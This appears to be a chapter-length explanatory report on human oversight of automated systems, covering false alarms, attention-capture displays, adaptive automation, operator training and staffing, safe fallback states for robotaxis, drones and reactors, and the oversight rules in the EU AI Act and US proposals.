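Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared warning systems that raised false alarms with ones that missed faults. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while checking whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range. Each student did 80 trials, half of which had a fault. Some students had no warning system, and the others had one of three kinds.

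| Warning system | Real faults announced | False alarms | Students' sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 |

The last two systems each made 32 errors, but the false alarms did more harm than the missed faults. Students who got false alarms were significantly worse at telling faults from normal readings than students with no warning system. Students whose system missed faults caught about 95% of those faults, apparently because they knew they had to watch the gauge themselves.

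Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means attending to other things while it is silent. In this experiment, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Even when no alarm had sounded, students with frequent false alarms tracked the target worse than those with a perfect system. A drone operator whose motor alarm often sounds falsely may therefore give more attention to the motors and less to everything else.

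The systems were far worse than most companies would accept, and each group had about eight students. Evidence from real work is more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 real alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, of which 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss true alerts or respond to them late more often. Controllers often acted before the alert, so many were evidently already watching the aircraft. An operator who depends on the alarm to know where to look may react differently.

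Some false alarm rates are much higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace over 11 months were false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed both real conflicts.

### Removing what holds a person's attention

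Making an alarm more noticeable may not help someone who is fixed on something else. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) instead tried briefly removing the picture the person was looking at. Twenty-three French defence staff operated a real ground robot by video link from a closed room. Their task was to steer it close to a target and read the words on both sides of the target. As they worked, the researchers triggered a low-battery warning, and the robot began to drive itself back to base.

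The participants had practised this failure and knew they should let the robot go. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a message, the control mode flashed twice, and the label for the current mission stage changed. Twelve people got only these signals. For the other 11, the video also disappeared for one second, and an explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation on top for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

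| After the battery warning | Ordinary signals | Video removed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the failure | 4 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Let the robot return | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Rise in heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats a minute | 1.6 beats a minute |

The eight people who missed the failure kept trying to take control from the robot. Its behaviour surprised them, but they had seen none of the three signals. The one person in the other group who carried on chose to, believing the battery would last.

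A difference this large is probably not due to chance, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from removing the video. No group saw the explanation over a video that stayed on, and only the second group had a pause in which the robot stood still. The eye movements are some evidence that removing the video contributed. Nine of the 11 looked at another part of the screen within the first second, before the explanation appeared, and five of them looked at the battery gauge.

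The researchers also triggered the removal at exactly the right moment. A real system would have to work out that the operator was neglecting something urgent. If it were wrong, it could blank a drone's video just as the operator was steering the drone away from a crowd. Dehais and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk.

In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a milder version that hides no information. Twenty-two experienced air traffic controllers guided simulated aircraft in two 15-minute sessions, each with six conflict alerts. In one session, a faint orange-red flash covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds with each alert. Controllers detected 69.4% of the alerts with the flash and 57.9% without it, and their average response time was 6.4 seconds with the flash and 9.7 seconds without it. They guided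 the aircraft about equally well in both sessions, whereas an earlier design that removed information had made people slower to resume their main task.

Nobody had told the controllers what the flash meant. The half who worked it out detected 91.7% of the alerts in that session. The other half, who thought the screen was faulty or that the researchers were trying to distract them, detected 47.0%. This suggests that explaining the flash would make it more effective. But the researchers asked about it afterwards, and controllers who noticed more alerts had more chances to connect them with the flash, so good detection may have led to understanding.

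### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does based on the operator's state. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a continuous loop. Sensors record signals such as heart rhythm, pupil size and eye movements, along with what the operator is doing. A model uses this data to estimate a state such as overload or fatigue. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the machine takes over a task or returns one. For example, a drone console might take over route planning while the operator deals with a failing motor, then hand it back when the workload drops.

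The parts of this loop work, at least in the laboratory. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) describes an early system that used brain waves to adjust automation and a later one that did so in simulated air traffic control. The benefits have been less consistent. In one comparison, they varied by task, and a system that reacted to heart rate reassigned tasks more often than one that reacted to performance. More frequent changes can add to the operator's work.

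In November 2026 Vogl argued that these systems rest on three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. If sensors show an operator's pupils widening and heart speeding up, the cause could be hard work, fear, surprise or a sensor fault, so the readings don't establish the operator's mental state. Even if the operator is working hard, they may be coping well, so a correct reading of their state doesn't predict a mistake. And even if a mistake is likely, taking over the other five drones could leave the operator unaware of what those drones are doing, so a forecast of harm doesn't show that a particular intervention would prevent it.

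The problem is worse when overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 50 of every 1,000 minutes. A detector that correctly flags 80% of those minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would intervene during 40 minutes of overload and, needlessly, during 95 other minutes. Real detectors may do worse; the eye-movement model in Ficarella's experiment did little better than guessing.

Vogl proposes that designers check each step separately and let the system do nothing when the evidence is weak. The system could also predict an event directly, such as a pilot straying from the approach path in the next 30 seconds, without guessing the person's mental state. In Vogl's invented example, a pilot's body shows signs of strain but the aircraft is on course, so the system changes nothing. Later the pilot's gaze narrows, their radio replies slow and the aircraft starts to drift, which could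 justify a small, reversible change. Vogl presents this as a proposal, without test results. A fair test would compare the system with one that gave operators the same amount of help at moments unrelated to their state. Without that comparison, any improvement might come from the help alone, which would make the sensors unnecessary.

### Handing tasks back and forth

Vogl and his colleagues at a US Army laboratory avoided the sensing problem so they could study the handover itself. They had 24 army aviators watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a target centred and manage fuel, all at once. A computer model estimated the aviators' workload from the combination of tasks under way, without body sensors. When the estimate was too high or too low, the system could automate a task or give it back. In some sessions it only suggested the automation and the aviator decided, and in others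 it imposed the change. The display either showed what the system was doing and why, or hid this.

Aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handover, one of the clearest effects in the study, but their workload did not reliably change. The fuller display increased workload and lowered awareness, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers recommend that systems ask before taking over a task, give explanations mainly on request or during training, and impose a change only in an emergency.

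The study is less convincing about trust. Aviators who chose the automation looked less at the tasks it was doing, which the researchers interpret as well-founded trust. But looking less could also reflect complacency, depending on how reliable the automation is.

A system that asks before it acts gives a busy operator one more thing to answer. An operator focused on a failing motor may never see the offer of help. The system could act by itself after a few seconds without a reply, but the operator might then discover the change only when something went wrong.

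### Training for stress and surprise

Stress training usually teaches people what stress does to them, gives them ways to control it, and then has them practise under growing pressure. Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies in a 1996 meta-analysis and found that such training reduced anxiety and improved performance, with a larger effect on anxiety. James Driskell and colleagues reported in 2001 that the benefit carried over when people faced a different source of stress or a different task. So someone who has practised landing a drone with loud noise in the background might also cope better with a tight deadline. However, these were laboratory stresses, so the results don't show how much the training would help in real danger.

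Practising a rare failure doesn't guarantee people will recognise it. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they regularly rehearsed. The pilots responded well when an emergency occurred just as in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. Landman's pilots had the same difficulty with surprise stalls.

Varied practice may help with this. In a later simulator experiment, Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots predictable failures and another group varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better on a new, unexpected problem. Both groups were small, but the result suggests a company should change the timing and cause of a simulated motor failure from one exercise to the next. In some exercises the motor should be healthy and the sensor faulty, so operators also practise rejecting their first explanation.

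Employers can also insert artificial faults into ordinary work. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. This makes targets less rare and lets employers measure how many the screeners catch. It works only if the artificial faults look real, because otherwise screeners could learn to spot the fakes.

### Practice, breaks and extra staff

Periodic manual control can counter complacency. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave people manual control of an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, then automated it again. These people later caught more of the automation's failures than those whose task stayed automated throughout. Manual control reduces routine performance somewhat if the machine normally does the job better, and it is unsuitable where a manual error could be disastrous.

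Steering by hand may also maintain the wrong skill. Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots' manual flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Someone who handles robotaxis' requests for help would similarly gain little from half an hour of driving. Practice at working out why a car has stopped would be closer to the job.

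Watches need to be very short to prevent the vigilance decrement, since much of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided it. Cutting a four-hour watch to two hours would do much less, although it could reduce tiredness. Handovers also take time. If the new operator needs three minutes to learn what six drones are doing, handovers would take up a tenth of each half-hour watch, and it might be unclear who should respond to a fault during those minutes.

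The content of the work also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The study didn't measure whether their preferred approaches caught more errors. Checking only known weaknesses could leave unknown ones undiscovered, so an overseer would still need to check some answers at random.

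Extra staff help when there are too few operators to handle the calls. In the earlier example of 20 vehicles in a power cut, about six were waiting after 15 minutes. If a second operator started work then, the two could clear that backlog in about four minutes. This assumes that the second operator can start immediately and that the calls don't depend on one another. Reserve staff who rarely do the job may be slow at it, and they would all have to be reachable during the emergency. Extra staff could not have helped in Tempe, where there was no time to call them.

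### Machines that stop by themselves

A machine that can reach a safe state without waiting for a response gives its supervisor more time than any alert can. Engineers of driverless cars call this state a minimal risk condition, and it usually means stopping somewhere safe. Because the car can stop without help, the supervisor's attention matters less in the first seconds, though someone still has to get the car moving again.

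Stopping has dangers of its own, and they depend on the machine and the place.

| Machine | Why stopping can be dangerous | A safer response while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | It may block a junction, a railway crossing or a fire engine | Clear the junction, then park |
| Multirotor drone | Hovering drains the battery, and the ground below may be crowded | Fly to a landing site chosen beforehand |
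| Airliner | It can't stop in the air | Hold height and speed away from hazards |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel still produces heat after the reaction stops | Keep cooling water flowing |
| AI agent moving files | Half of the files may be missing from both places | Finish or undo the current step |

The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down automatically when the damage occurred. Right after a shutdown, the fuel gives off roughly 6 or 7% of the heat it produces at full power, so the plant still needed cooling. If a system needs continuing attention after it shuts down, the shutdown only changes what the supervisor has to watch.

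Moving to a safe place can also cause harm. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer, although pulling over is the better response to many minor collisions. A machine that requests help may be doing so because it can't assess its situation well enough to choose the safer response.

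How long a fallback state remains safe also matters. If a drone can hover for eight minutes and the operator usually answers within three, hovering is a reasonable way to wait. In a citywide emergency, the wait could grow to ten minutes, and the same response would end in a forced landing. San Francisco's power cut created this problem on a larger scale, because stopped cars that are only a nuisance individually can close streets when there are hundreds of them. Companies therefore have to test a fallback with the whole fleet using it at once. Reducing unnecessary requests, as Waymo did afterwards, also means fewer cars have to stop.

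### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

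These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or drones, which have their own European safety laws, but lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write further rules under those laws.

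Article 14 covers several problems in this field, including bad displays, overtrust and unsafe stops. It sets no limit on workload, number of systems per person or response time. A company could provide a clear screen and a stop button but assign each overseer so many cases that nobody has time to use them. Such oversight is arguably ineffective and therefore illegal, but a court would have to decide how much time is enough. The idea of "meaningful human control", which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons, has a similar weakness. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that it has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use directly in legislation.

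American proposals on remote operators are no more specific about workload. The FAA's proposed drone rule would leave the number of drones per person to case-by-case judgement. Senator Markey has called for federal scrutiny of robotaxi companies' remote operations, but his office's findings mainly concern where operators work, what licences they hold and how long signals take. California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles require companies to answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. That addresses the trouble San Francisco's officials had in reaching Waymo, but it doesn't limit how long a stopped car may wait for an agent.

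Other industries have limits that inspectors can measure. US rules allow a two-pilot airline crew eight or nine hours of flying in a duty period, depending on when it starts. This protects against tiredness but doesn't limit how busy those hours are. The alarm benchmarks for industrial plants come closer to a workload limit. They are industry guidance without the force of law, although HSE lists the guide containing them among its good-practice references.

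HSE also asks plants to treat the operator as part of the safety equipment. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that relies on an operator's response to an alarm to prevent a major accident must state how much that response reduces the risk. A tenfold reduction means that the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses fail, as a whole, once in every ten times they are needed. If the plant claims a larger reduction, all three must meet the stricter standard for safety systems. The guidance doesn't specify how reliable an operator is, so the plant must justify its own figure.

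A legal limit on workload would be hard to write, because researchers have no common scale for judging when a person is overloaded. A limit on waiting time would be easier. For example, a regulator could require a robotaxi company to answer 95% of its cars' requests within a minute, even when requests triple. The regulator would also have to check the answers, because agents could meet the limit by replying carelessly. And it would need to know how often the cars ask for help, a figure that all seven companies refused to give Markey.
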